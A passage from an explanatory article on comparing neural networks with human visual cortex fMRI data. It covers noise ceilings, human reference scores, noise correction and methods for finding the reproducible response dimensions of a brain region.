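# Comparing neural networks with human visual cortex: does equal prediction accuracy mean shared dimensions?

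## What a prediction score measures and what it leaves out

Vision researchers often compare artificial neural networks with the human visual cortex, the part at the back of the brain that processes what the eyes take in. An artificial vision network is a program built from layers of simple units. For any image, each unit outputs a number, its activation, and training on a large collection of images sets the strength of the connections between units. Researchers show the same photographs to the network and to a person in a brain scanner, then test how accurately the network's activations predict the person's brain responses. They hope a good match will teach them something about how the brain processes images, and perhaps how to build better artificial systems.

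Comparisons between neural networks and visual cortex usually give each network one score, its prediction accuracy. This score can rank networks, but it doesn't show which parts of the brain's response each network predicted. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) set out to identify those parts in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*.

### Brain responses and their noise

When neurons become active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to that part of the brain, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the resulting magnetic change. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2016) therefore describes the signal as an indirect measure of neural activity that combines changes in blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation. The signal is slow, peaking about five seconds after an image appears. It is also coarse, because the scanner returns one value for each small box of brain,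 called a voxel, and a typical voxel holds a few million neurons. Some studies map the data onto a model of the folded cortical surface, where points called vertices take the place of voxels. Researchers reduce the signal to one response strength per voxel or vertex each time an image appears.

Voxels belong to regions, and researchers usually analyse each region separately. The early visual regions are maps in which neighbouring points in the cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. V1, the primary visual cortex, lies along a deep fold called the calcarine sulcus. V2 and V3 wrap around it in V-shapes, so studies often split them into dorsal (upper) and ventral (lower) parts. The fourth map, hV4, sits on the underside of the brain next to ventral V3. According to *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* (2023), the lower-level maps precisely measure simple features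 at particular places, and later maps build more complicated representations from those measurements.

Some of the maps are harder to measure than others. *Identification of the ventral occipital visual field maps in the human brain* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2017) treats finding V1 to V3 as routine but lists several difficulties with hV4. Simple contrast patterns drive hV4 less reliably, a large vein often wipes out the signal near the map's outer edge, and no feature of the map marks where that edge is. A low score in hV4 may therefore be partly due to measurement problems.

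Noise affects every region. If a person looks at the same photograph twice, the two responses differ because of the scanner, head movement and brain activity unrelated to the photograph. Researchers reduce this noise by showing each image several times and averaging the responses. The repeats also let them estimate how much of a voxel's response is signal, the part that depends on the image.

Much of the work on this subject uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022) describe in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes in 30 to 40 scanning sessions over a year. The scanner had a 7-tesla magnet, which gives a cleaner signal than weaker ones, and the voxels measured 1.8 mm. To keep people attentive, the researchers had them report whether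 they had seen each photograph before. The researchers planned to show each image three times, with 1,000 images common to all eight people and the rest unique to one person. Four people finished all 40 sessions, but the others had to stop at 30 to 32, partly because the scanner was due for decommissioning. As a result, only 515 images were seen three times by all eight people. To select participants for the study, Allen and colleagues screened 14 candidates and invited the ones with the best data.

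Allen and colleagues used the repeats to compute a noise ceiling for each voxel, the largest share of its response variance that any model could explain. They assume that a response is signal plus random noise. If s is the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to the noise's, and n is the number of showings averaged together, the ceiling is s² / (s² + 1/n). In visual cortex, the ceiling averaged about 36% with three showings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.60 between prediction and measurement. For a single showing, a voxel with that ceiling would have a ceiling of only about 16%. Even a correlation of 0.5 can therefore be close to the highest that any model could reach.

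### From activations to a score

The usual method is an encoding model, a formula that predicts the brain's response from a description of the image. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* (2026) describes it in two stages. First, a fixed transformation turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Then a separate linear model for each voxel predicts the response from those features. The features can come from sources other than a neural network. Earlier researchers used banks of filters tuned to edges for V1 to V3, and labels for objects and actions for regions further along the visual pathway.

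With a network, the features are activations. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, took activations from several layers of each network, averaged each one over all positions in the image, and joined the layers into one list. For ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, that gave 960 features per photograph. (Averaging over positions throws away where in the image a feature occurred. That is a real loss when the target is a map of the visual field, and a different choice of features could well change the score.)

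The next step is to divide the images into a training set for fitting the linear model and a test set for evaluating it. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) follows a common division of the Natural Scenes Dataset, with a training set of up to 9,000 images that only one person saw and a test set of up to 1,000 shared images. Nakamura and colleagues also wanted to predict one person's responses from another's, so they used only the 515 images that everyone had seen. They repeated the analysis over five divisions, each with 309 training and 103 test images. Scores from the two designs are not comparable, because a model trained on 9,000 images has a large advantage over one trained on 309.

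Fitting means finding a weight for every feature in every voxel. With 960 features and 309 images there are more unknown weights than observations, and ordinary regression could reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included, and then fail on new images. Ridge regression prevents this by penalising large weights. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) gives the standard formula: choose the weights W that minimise

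‖Y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

where X holds the features of the training images, Y the measured responses, and α sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. Researchers pick α by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training set and checking the fit on the remainder. The range they search can be very wide; *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* tries ten values between 1 and 10¹⁰.

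The researcher then applies the fitted weights to the features of the test images to predict each voxel's responses. For each voxel, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses across the test images, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. Averaging these correlations over all the voxels in a region gives the prediction accuracy for that region in that person. Many studies, including *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, then average over people to get one score per network and region.

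Some studies also correct for noise. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) fits 80 pretrained networks to each of the eight people in two regions. It then squares each voxel's correlation and divides the result by the voxel's noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.30 in a voxel with a 36% ceiling becomes 0.25, a quarter of the explainable variance. This correction makes voxels of different quality easier to compare, but the final score is still an average.

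According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), if a model predicts activity in some part of the brain, then some of the information in the model's features is also present in that part. This is a fairly weak conclusion, because it doesn't identify which information is shared.

### Many networks, nearly the same score

The main alternative to encoding models is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tests whether two systems find the same pairs of images similar. The researcher measures how different the brain's response patterns are for every pair of images and records the results in a table called a dissimilarity matrix. A second table holds the same distances computed from the network's activations, and the correlation between the two tables is the score. In its basic form, RSA fits no weights and doesn't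 predict voxel responses. It also doesn't need to match units with voxels, because it compares only the distances between images. Like encoding models, though, it has the drawback of reducing the comparison to a single number.

The problem became hard to ignore with representational similarity analysis (RSA). In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) used RSA to compare nine networks with the brain activity of 24 people who had viewed 62 images. The networks had all learned to classify photographs, but they ranged from 8 to 201 layers and from 1.24 million to 138 million parameters. The comparison focused on inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual region that represents objects, but also included V1. Storrs and colleagues also reweighted the networks' features to fit the brain data better, because a network might have "the right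 features in the wrong proportions". For example, two networks might both contain detectors for edges of every orientation, but one might have most of its units tuned to a single orientation.

Before this reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed in IT by more than the variation among people. Afterwards none did, and the same was true in V1. Storrs and colleagues concluded that what the networks share matters more than how they differ. The tie is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the study used only 62 images, all of cut-out objects on a grey background, and counted a difference as meaningful only if it exceeded the variation in the human data. Measurement noise inflates that variation, so noisier data make a tie more likely. Even without measurement noise, the networks could match the brain in different respects and still get the same total score.

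### Response spaces and dimensions

We can use geometry to make "different respects" precise. If a region had only two voxels, each image would produce two responses, and we could plot the image as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first voxel's response on one axis and the second's on the other. With 500 voxels there are 500 axes, and each image is still one point. The space defined by these axes is the region's response space.

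A dimension is a direction in that space. In the two-voxel case, one direction is "both voxels respond more" and another, at right angles to it, is "the first responds more and the second less". With more voxels, a dimension is still a weighted pattern over them, and every image has a position along it. A dimension carries a lot of variance if the images are widely spread along it. It doesn't have to correspond to something we have a name for, such as "faces" or "vertical edges", and a single voxel usually contributes to many dimensions.

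Suppose a target has three independent dimensions whose signal variances, excluding noise, are 6, 2 and 2, for a total of 10. Source A predicts all the variance along dimension 1 and none along the others. Source B predicts two thirds of the variance along dimension 1 and all of it along dimension 2.

| Dimension | Signal variance | Variance source A predicts | Variance source B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
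| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Both sources explain 60% of the signal, so they would tie on a leaderboard, even though source B predicts dimension 2 perfectly and source A contains nothing about it. The equal scores also don't show that neither source predicts dimension 3. This example uses variance explained. An average of voxel correlations is a different statistic, but it also combines all the dimensions into one number.

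The ambiguity would vanish for a source that explained all 10 units, since it would miss nothing. Real models explain less, and even the network that Allen and colleagues trained directly on the brain data came close to the noise ceiling without reaching it. The smaller a dimension's variance, the less the score drops when a source misses it. Missing a dimension that carries 2% of the signal lowers the variance explained by two percentage points, which a source can easily make up by predicting other dimensions better.

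Nakamura and colleagues use a "source" to predict the responses of a "target". A source is either a network's activations or another person's brain responses, and a target is one region in one hemisphere of one person. They divide V1, V2 and V3 into dorsal and ventral parts and add hV4, which makes seven regions per hemisphere and 112 targets across the eight people. The question is whether two sources that predict the same target equally accurately also recover the same reproducible dimensions of its responses, and in particular whether a network recovers the dimensions that another person's brain recovers.

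Three claims about a network are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. Showing that the network predicts well requires only its score on held-out images and an estimate of the noise ceiling. Showing that it predicts as well as a brain does also requires predicting the target from another person's responses to the same images and comparing the two scores. Showing that it recovers the same dimensions as a brain does requires finding the target's dimensions and checking them against both sources. If a second person's brain predicts the target exactly as source B does, then source A predicts as well as a brain does, since both score 60%, but source A still misses dimension 2 entirely.

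## Setting the human reference: how well one brain predicts another

To show that a network predicts a brain region as well as another brain does, a researcher needs a score for the other brain, called the human reference. There are several ways to compute this score, and the choice can determine whether a network seems to predict as well as a human brain or much worse.

### A noise ceiling or a second person

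The noise ceiling comes from the target brain's repeated responses, and the gap between a model's accuracy and the ceiling shows how much signal is left to explain. But another human brain might not reach the ceiling, because people's visual areas differ in size, shape and fine-grained organisation, and some of what one brain does may have no counterpart in another. A network that stops at 80% of the ceiling may already predict the target as well as another person's brain can.

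Researchers can measure how well one person's brain predicts another's by replacing the network's activations with a second person's voxel responses. Ho, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) did this for all 20 ordered pairs of five people in *Inter-individual deep image reconstruction via hierarchical neural code conversion*. For each pair, they used ridge regression to predict every voxel in the target's visual cortex from the source's whole visual cortex, training on responses to two showings of 1,200 photographs. On 50 new photographs, the correlation between predicted and measured responses, normalised by the noise ceiling, averaged 0.53 per voxel, or about half the ceiling. The method does find real correspondences between people, since the regressions learned to link matching visual areas in the two brains without information about which area a voxel belonged to.

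A different method gives a smaller gap. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used the Natural Scenes Dataset to learn a compact code for each of eight people's brain responses, based on that person's repeated viewings. They then rotated the eight codes into a common space without using any image that two people had both seen. For each of four target people, they fitted a decoder that turns the common code back into voxel responses. When they fed the decoder another person's code for 515 new images, its predictions correlated with the target's measured responses at 0.350 on average, compared with 0.431 for the target's own code. By this measure, another person's code predicted the responses about 81% as well as the target's own.

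The 0.431 is not a noise ceiling. The target's own code comes from the same measurements the decoder has to reproduce, so it can include some of their noise, which raises the figure. Compressing the responses into a code also loses some signal, which lowers it. The comparison is still useful because both numbers come from the same decoder.

The results also vary between targets. Averaged over the seven other people, the between-person correlation is 0.40 for the easiest of the four targets to predict and 0.30 for the hardest. But dividing it by the target's own figure gives 79% to 83% for all four. A network that scores 0.35 would exceed the human reference for the hardest target and fall below it for the easiest, so the comparison must use the same target for both sources.

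Comparing a network's scores across regions also requires a human reference for each region. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) uses RSA to measure how much people in the Natural Scenes Dataset agree with one another in each of 180 regions per hemisphere. People agreed more in regions with a more reliable signal. Vision networks also matched people better where people agreed more with one another, and a simple curve relating the two measures had an R² of 0.94. If a network scores higher in V1 than in some later region, much of the difference may therefore come from V1 having more reliable, shared signal to match.

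### One other person or an average of several

The source can be one other person or the average of everyone except the target. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, computed both references for ten people who had watched short videos. For the pairwise reference, they drew five other people for each target, which gave 50 pairs, and averaged the scores. For the other, they predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine. The second reference was substantially higher.

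We should expect this, because averaging over nine people cancels much of the measurement noise, along with features that only one of the nine brains has. The average mostly reflects what people have in common, with less noise than any one person's data.

The pairwise reference suits the claim that a network could pass for one more person, but it falls when the scans are noisy, so a worse scanner makes the standard easier to meet. The averaged reference is less sensitive to noise in any one person's data, and Höfling and colleagues suggest that it may be a more meaningful target for models. But an individual brain may fall below it, so a network that does so may still be brain-like. The averaged reference also depends on how many people are averaged, so it is hard to compare between a study of four people and a study of ten.

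### How flexible the mapping should be

The next choice is how to translate one brain's responses into another's. The strictest option pairs each voxel or neuron in the source with one in the target. A looser option is to rotate the whole response space, which keeps the distances between images unchanged. General linear regression is looser still, because it can also stretch some dimensions and shrink others. RSA compares only the distances, so its score is lower when two brains' responses differ by stretching, but not when they differ only by a rotation.

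Many researchers have worried that linear regression can make almost any network fit brain data, and so can't separate good models from bad ones. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using data from brains to decide how flexible the mapping should be. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Researchers identify this class by comparing brains, then use the same class to compare networks with brains.

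To compare candidates, they measure accuracy and also specificity, which is high when a mapping makes the same area look alike in different people while keeping different areas apart. For each area in each person, let a be the average dissimilarity to the same area in other people, and b the average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and they average it over people and areas. Suppose a fairly flexible mapping gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. The score is 0.5. A very strict mapping might give a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, because it fails to match even the same area in two people, and its score would be only 0.11. Strictness alone therefore doesn't make a mapping discriminating.

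Thobani and colleagues mapped brain responses between people in the Natural Scenes Dataset for seven visual areas, using 1,000 images. Ridge regression had the highest accuracy and specificity. Soft matching, a version of one-to-one pairing that allows for populations of different sizes, had low accuracy and specificity. Sparse regression, which pushes most weights to zero, was also less accurate and less specific than ridge regression.

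Ridge regression is the best mapping tried so far for fMRI, but a better one may exist. In simulated networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, Thobani and colleagues got better predictions from a mapping that undoes each unit's non-linear output function, applies a linear map and then reapplies the function. An approximate version also helped with recordings from mice. It gave no noticeable gain over ridge regression in human fMRI, perhaps because each voxel combines signals from so many neurons. With only 1,000 images, they could not test a very flexible mapping on the human data.

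Electrode recordings seem at first to point the other way. Lipman, Grossman and colleagues, in *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex*, analysed recordings from 19 epilepsy patients who viewed pictures of faces, houses, tools and other categories. They fitted one-to-one pairings, rotations and general linear maps between patients. The linear maps necessarily fitted the training images best because they have the most freedom. On new images, rotations did better than linear maps in 9 of 12 comparisons, a sign that the linear maps had overfitted.

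The two findings are compatible if the problem is the lack of a penalty on large weights. Lipman and colleagues fitted their linear maps by plain least squares, with few electrodes and few images. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tried all three approaches on the same fMRI codes, with up to 485 shared images for training. They used one person's code to identify which of 515 images another person had seen. The correct image ranked 1.64 on average with ridge regression, 1.68 with a rotation and 3.15 with unpenalised linear regression. So a penalised linear map is a reasonable default for fMRI, and a rotation does almost as well with much less freedom. Whichever mapping researchers choose, they have to use the same one to predict from another brain and from the network.

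### The NeuroAI Turing Test

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a formal criterion based on how closely brains match each other. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Their version also requires its internal activity to be as close to a brain's as one brain's activity is to another's. They also complain that papers often leave brain-to-brain scores in the supplement and report progress against the within-person noise ceiling, which makes networks look further from the goal than they are.

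The test starts with a measure M of how far apart two sets of responses are. The researcher can choose regression, RSA or something else. Applying M to every pair of different individuals i and j gives one set of distances, and applying it to the model m and each individual gives another:

Δ_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) : i ≠ j}

Δ_model = {M(Xₘ, Xᵢ)}

Here X stands for the measured responses. A two-sample test, such as a permutation test, then checks whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution. The model passes if the difference is not significant and its distances are not systematically larger on a summary such as the mean.

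With eight people and regression, there are 56 ordered pairs of brains but only eight distances to the model. A test on so few values can easily miss a real difference, so a model can pass more easily in a small study than in a large one. The 56 values are also not independent, because each person appears in 14 of them. Höfling and colleagues accounted for this in their own data by using a sample size of ten people, not 50 pairs, to estimate uncertainty. A study would provide stronger evidence if it set a margin in advance and showed that the model's distances stay within it.

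By this standard, some networks are already close. Feather and colleagues report that on common benchmarks from macaque inferior temporal cortex and human fMRI, networks reach about 90% of the consistency between individuals. The figure for mouse visual cortex is nearly as high. But the best models fall far below the consistency between individuals in primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, and models also fall clearly short in human auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers need new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

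One objection is that the test is too lenient. If the recordings are noisy or cover few neurons, two brains will look less alike than they are, and many models will match the resulting low score. Feather and colleagues accept this, and describe the measured consistency as a lower bound on the true one. They attribute the problem to the dataset rather than the test, and recommend checking how consistency changes as researchers add neurons, images or repetitions. If it keeps rising, the dataset is too small, but if it levels off, the remaining differences between individuals are probably real. When each animal has only a few recorded neurons, they suggest pooling the neurons of all the other animals into one large source.

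This answer is fair, but a pass means little until someone has shown that the consistency has levelled off, and few studies have enough data to show that.

The opposite objection is that the test may be so strict that every model fails. Feather and colleagues reply that models have already come close to passing for the first 200 milliseconds of activity in macaque visual cortex, for mouse visual cortex, and for the medial entorhinal cortex of rodents, an area involved in navigation. They think the areas where all models fail, including hearing and language, are the most useful to work on next.

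### Correcting for noise

A network produces the same activations every time it is given an image, but a brain's responses vary, so a raw comparison puts the brain at a disadvantage as a predictor. Suppose two people had exactly the same signal in a region, and 60% of the variance in each person's measured responses was signal (a reliability of 0.6). The correlation between their responses could not exceed √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.60. A noiseless network with that same signal could reach a correlation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with either person's responses.

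Feather and colleagues correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the noise on both sides:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of predictions × reliability of target)

To estimate these quantities, the researcher splits the repeated trials into two halves, fits a mapping on the first half, and uses it to predict the target's responses to the test images. The raw correlation is between these predictions and the target's responses from the second half. To measure the reliability of the predictions, the researcher fits the mapping separately on each half and correlates the two sets of predictions. To measure the reliability of the target, the researcher correlates its responses in the two halves. Half the trials give noisier estimates than the full set, so the researcher then raises each reliability with the Spearman-Brown formula, which turns a correlation of r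 between halves into 2r / (1 + r). For example, 0.43 becomes 0.60.

The correction can change which source wins, as in this invented example:

| Source | Raw correlation | Reliability of predictions | Reliability of target | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Noiseless network | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

The network has a higher raw score than the other person, so it is the better tool for predicting the target's scans from whatever data are available. After correction, the other person scores higher, and the corrected scores are the relevant ones for judging which source has more in common with the target's underlying signal.

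The formula is only approximate for fitted regressions. Its derivation assumes that the correlation between predictions and noisy data equals the correlation between predictions and the true signal multiplied by the correlation between the true signal and the noisy data. Feather and colleagues say that this holds for Gaussian noise but may fail in other cases once a fitted mapping is involved. Noise in the source responses also changes the regression weights, and comparing the halves cannot reveal this if the weights shift in the same direction in both, because the two sets of predictions will still agree with each other.

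Even the reliability of 1.0 in the table is idealised. The network's activations have no noise, but its regression weights are fitted to the target's noisy responses, so its predictions will differ somewhat between the halves. If their reliability were below about 0.78, the network's corrected score would rise above 0.58 and the network would again have the higher score. Small differences between corrected scores therefore call for some caution.

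### When networks reach the human reference

Höfling and colleagues show how much the conclusion can depend on these choices. They compared 47 pretrained image and video networks with the brain activity of ten people watching three-second videos. Each person saw 1,000 training videos three times and 102 test videos ten times. For each of 19 visual regions, they used the training videos to choose each network's best layer and scored that layer on the test videos, once with ridge regression and once with RSA.

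How close the networks came to the pairwise human reference depended on the method of comparison. With regression, the best networks reached or passed the reference in almost all regions, but with RSA they did not. The network with the highest scores overall, a version of the video model V-JEPA 2, reached 86% of the pairwise RSA reference in V6, a region in the upper part of visual cortex, but only 57% in V1, 53% in V4 and 30% in the fusiform face complex.

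Part of the explanation is that regression can reweight a network's features, while RSA counts features in the wrong proportions as a mismatch. Noise in the data may also contribute. Regression between two people learns its weights from training responses averaged over only three showings, whereas RSA needs no training and uses test responses from ten showings. Noise in the source brain therefore probably lowers the human reference more for regression than for RSA, and the regression scores were not corrected for this noise.

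Even networks that reached the pairwise reference left most of the response unexplained in many regions. In V1, one of the V-JEPA 2 networks explained 17% of the variance, which was among the best results there. Höfling and colleagues point out that there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well, so a tie between two networks is least informative when both scores are low. For most regions, they found several networks whose average scores were within the margin of error of the best one, despite differences in architecture, training data and training task. They then distinguished these networks by how each one relates to other brain regions.

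### Why a network can beat a brain

A program could predict a person's visual cortex better than another human visual cortex can. The simplest reason is noise in the source brain, which can be enough by itself, as the example above shows. A small set of training images makes the problem worse. It hurts predictions from both programs and brains, but with a brain the regression also has to cope with noise in every source voxel while it learns the weights. Feather and colleagues cite work on mice in which a larger set of images increased the consistency between animals.

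A network can also exceed the human reference partly because it has more features to choose from. Höfling and colleagues chose the best of up to 15 layers for each region, whereas the human source had to use the same region in another person. Nakamura and colleagues also restrict the human source to the corresponding region. That restriction makes sense if the question is whether V1 in one person resembles V1 in another.

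Another possibility is that the network resembles an average brain. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A network trained on many images might learn what people's visual systems have in common without the peculiarities of any one of them. It would then predict a new person's brain responses better than another person's could. They suggest this explanation but do not test it for vision.

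Researchers could separate the average-brain explanation from the noise explanation. Showing the source person each image more times reduces the noise but leaves that person's peculiarities in place. Averaging over several people reduces both. If extra repetitions are enough for the human source to predict as well as the network, noise was the main reason it had predicted worse. If the human source matches the network only after averaging over people, the average-brain explanation becomes more plausible.

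Networks do not always predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also used networks to identify which of the 515 images a person had seen, by predicting the person's code from each network's final layer with ridge regression. The correct image ranked 5.86 on average for the best of four networks, compared with 2.11 when another person's code was used instead. This comparison somewhat favours the brains, because both people's codes came from the same kind of encoder and the networks might have done better with earlier layers.

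All of these references give only a score for how well a second brain predicts the target brain, whereas Nakamura and colleagues find which dimensions of the target's response other human brains usually recover.

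## Finding the reproducible dimensions of the target brain

A researcher needs a list of the dimensions of a region's response before testing which of them a network recovers. The list has to be the same for every source, because any source judged only on the dimensions it predicts would appear to recover all of them.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore identify the dimensions from the target brain's own repeated responses, without using any network or any other person's brain. The resulting set of dimensions, each with a weight, is the target reference. The responses that define it are not used to choose a network's layers or fit its predictions.

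### Why variance is a poor guide

The standard way to find dimensions in data is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the images are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to that one, and so on. But PCA ranks directions by total variance, which includes noise. Suppose the signal has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1 along direction A, while the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 5 along direction B. PCA ranks B first because its total variance is 6 and A's is 4, even though five sixths of B's variance is noise.

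Directions like B are likely in fMRI because a head movement changes the signal in many voxels at once. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) rejected ordinary PCA because it mixes signal with noise in this way.

The alternative is to look for directions that recur when the person sees the same photographs again. This standard ranks a weak direction that recurs every time above a strong one that doesn't. Strong directions tend to be reproducible too, but Nakamura and colleagues found only partial overlap between the strongest directions and the most reproducible ones.

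### Building the target reference

The analysis uses the 515 shared photographs that everyone saw three times, as does *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025). Requiring three showings excludes many images. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) had 907 shared images available for all eight people, and Gauthaman and colleagues had 766 that everyone saw at least twice. Two showings would be enough to split the data into two halves. Requiring a third reduces the noise but leaves about a third fewer images than requiring two.

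Nakamura and colleagues first rescale each vertex's responses within each scanning session to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The five test sets of 103 images are the same for everyone. Each of the 112 targets has a separate reference for each test set, for a total of 560 references.

For a given target and test set, the researchers first randomly split each image's three showings into a set of one and a set of two. They then average the responses within each set, which gives two versions of the responses to the same 103 images, Y₁ and Y₂.

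The next step is to predict Y₂ from Y₁. The method is ridge regression with one extra condition, a limit on the rank of the weight matrix B:

minimise ‖Y₂ − Y₁B‖² + α‖B‖², with rank(B) ≤ k

The limit means every predicted response is a mixture of at most k fixed patterns over the vertices. A typical target has about 600 vertices, so its response space has about 600 axes. If k is 2, the predictions for all 103 images lie on one plane in that space.

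Nakamura and colleagues choose k and α by cross-validation within the 103 images, trying ranks from 1 to 20 and six penalties from 10 to 10⁶. They take the combination with the smallest rank among those that score within one standard error of the best.

They then keep the k patterns and discard the predictions. From the patterns they compute a projector P, a matrix that takes any response pattern and returns the part of it that can be written as a weighted sum of the k patterns. Projectors are convenient because two fits that describe the same plane with different pairs of axes have the same projector.

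They repeat the fit in the opposite direction, predicting Y₁ from Y₂, and do all of this for 20 random splits. The target reference R is the average of the 40 projectors:

R = (1/40) Σ (P₁→₂ + P₂→₁), summed over the 20 splits

The eigenvectors of R are the target's dimensions. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Each eigenvalue of R lies between 0 and 1 and is the dimension's weight. It equals the share of that dimension that lies inside a fit's subspace, averaged over the 40 fits. A direction that lies inside all 40 subspaces gets a weight of 1. A direction that lies inside 20 subspaces and entirely outside the other 20 gets 0.5, and so does one that lies halfway inside all 40. We therefore can't tell from an intermediate weight whether only some fits found the direction or all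 of them found it in part.

Small disagreements between fits produce extra dimensions with small weights. Suppose every fit has rank 1, and half of them give one direction while the other half give a direction 45 degrees away. The leading eigenvector lies midway between the two, with a weight of 0.85, and a second eigenvector at right angles to it has the remaining weight of 0.15.

Nakamura and colleagues justify using the eigenvectors with a known theorem about symmetric matrices. For any chosen number of dimensions, the leading eigenvectors span the subspace that overlaps most, on average, with the 40 fits. They also prove that the error from using a limited number of random splits shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of splits. But every split reuses the same three showings, so adding splits can't reduce the error that comes from having only three noisy showings.

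### Why noise cancels between halves

The argument for splitting the repeats is short. Write each half as signal plus noise:

Y₁ = S + E₁
Y₂ = S + E₂

S is the response that the photographs produce every time, and E₁ and E₂ are the noise in each half. The covariance between the halves has four parts:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov(S, S) + Cov(S, E₂) + Cov(E₁, S) + Cov(E₁, E₂)

If the noise is independent of the signal, the second and third parts are zero. If the noise in one half is also independent of the noise in the other, the fourth part is zero, leaving only the covariance of the signal. In the earlier example, with those noise variances in each half, direction B had a variance of 6, but the covariance between its halves is only 1. The covariance for direction A is 3, so A now comes first, as it should.

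This result about covariance assumes unlimited data. With 103 images, the noise terms don't cancel exactly, and the fitted patterns also depend on the penalty and the choice of rank. The proof gives good reason to expect the procedure to favour signal, but it doesn't guarantee that every dimension in the reference is signal.

The noise in the two halves may also not be independent. Suppose a person is drowsy for part of a session and sees the same photograph twice during that time. If the split puts one showing in each half, the drowsiness affects both halves, and the method counts its effect as signal. If this shared noise had a variance of 2 along direction B, the covariance there would rise from 1 to 3, the same as along direction A. Rescaling within each session removes differences between sessions but not drifts within one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude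 every such effect, though the references hardly changed when they balanced the halves across sessions and scanning runs.

A dimension can be reproducible without being visual. If a photograph makes someone move their eyes in the same way each time, the resulting brain activity will also pass the reproducibility test.

### A handful of dimensions

In these data, the reference weights were concentrated in very few dimensions. The first three held 88.6% of the total weight on average, and the first ten held 97.4%, in response spaces of 307 to 1,117 axes.

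Nakamura and colleagues also report an effective rank, which summarises how many dimensions share the weight:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the total weight that dimension j holds. Four dimensions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four holds 70% and the others 10% each, the effective rank drops to about 2.6. The median across targets was 5.12.

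The small number of dimensions follows largely from the small ranks that cross-validation selected, so we shouldn't read these figures as a direct measurement of the brain. A projector of rank k contributes exactly k to the sum of the weights, so the weights in a reference add up to the average rank of its 40 fits. The median selected rank was 3.33. No dimension can have a weight above 1, so when the weights add up to 3.33, the first three dimensions can hold at most 90% of the total. The average of 88.6% is close to that limit, which suggests that the splits agreed well about the leading dimensions. The effective rank can't be lower than the average rank, and equals it only if all 40 fits agree perfectly. The gap between 3.33 and 5.12 therefore comes from directions that some fits found and others didn't.

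The percentages are also shares of weight, which measures how consistently a dimension appears across fits. A dimension with 1% of the weight may carry more or less than 1% of the signal.

Predictions that used only the selected dimensions were nearly as accurate as unrestricted predictions. This supports the small ranks, because the fits can't have missed much that affects accuracy. But faint dimensions barely affect accuracy, so the fits could still have missed many of them.

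### Thousands of dimensions in the same dataset

Gauthaman and colleagues analysed data from the same eight people and reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They argue that visual cortex has no small, fixed number of dimensions, and that reliable signal continues across as many dimensions as the data can resolve.

Their method, cross-decomposition, also relies on repeats. For one person, let X₁ be the responses to the first showing of each image and X₂ the responses to the second. The researchers divide the images into eight groups and train on seven of them. They compute the covariance between every voxel in X₁ and every voxel in X₂, then factor the resulting matrix with a singular value decomposition:

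(1/n) X₁ᵀX₂ = UΣVᵀ

where n is the number of training images. Each column of U is a direction for the first showing, and the matching column of V is a direction for the second. The pairs run from the largest covariance to the smallest, and a pair's place in this order is its rank. (This is a different use of the word from the rank of a regression, which is a number of dimensions.)

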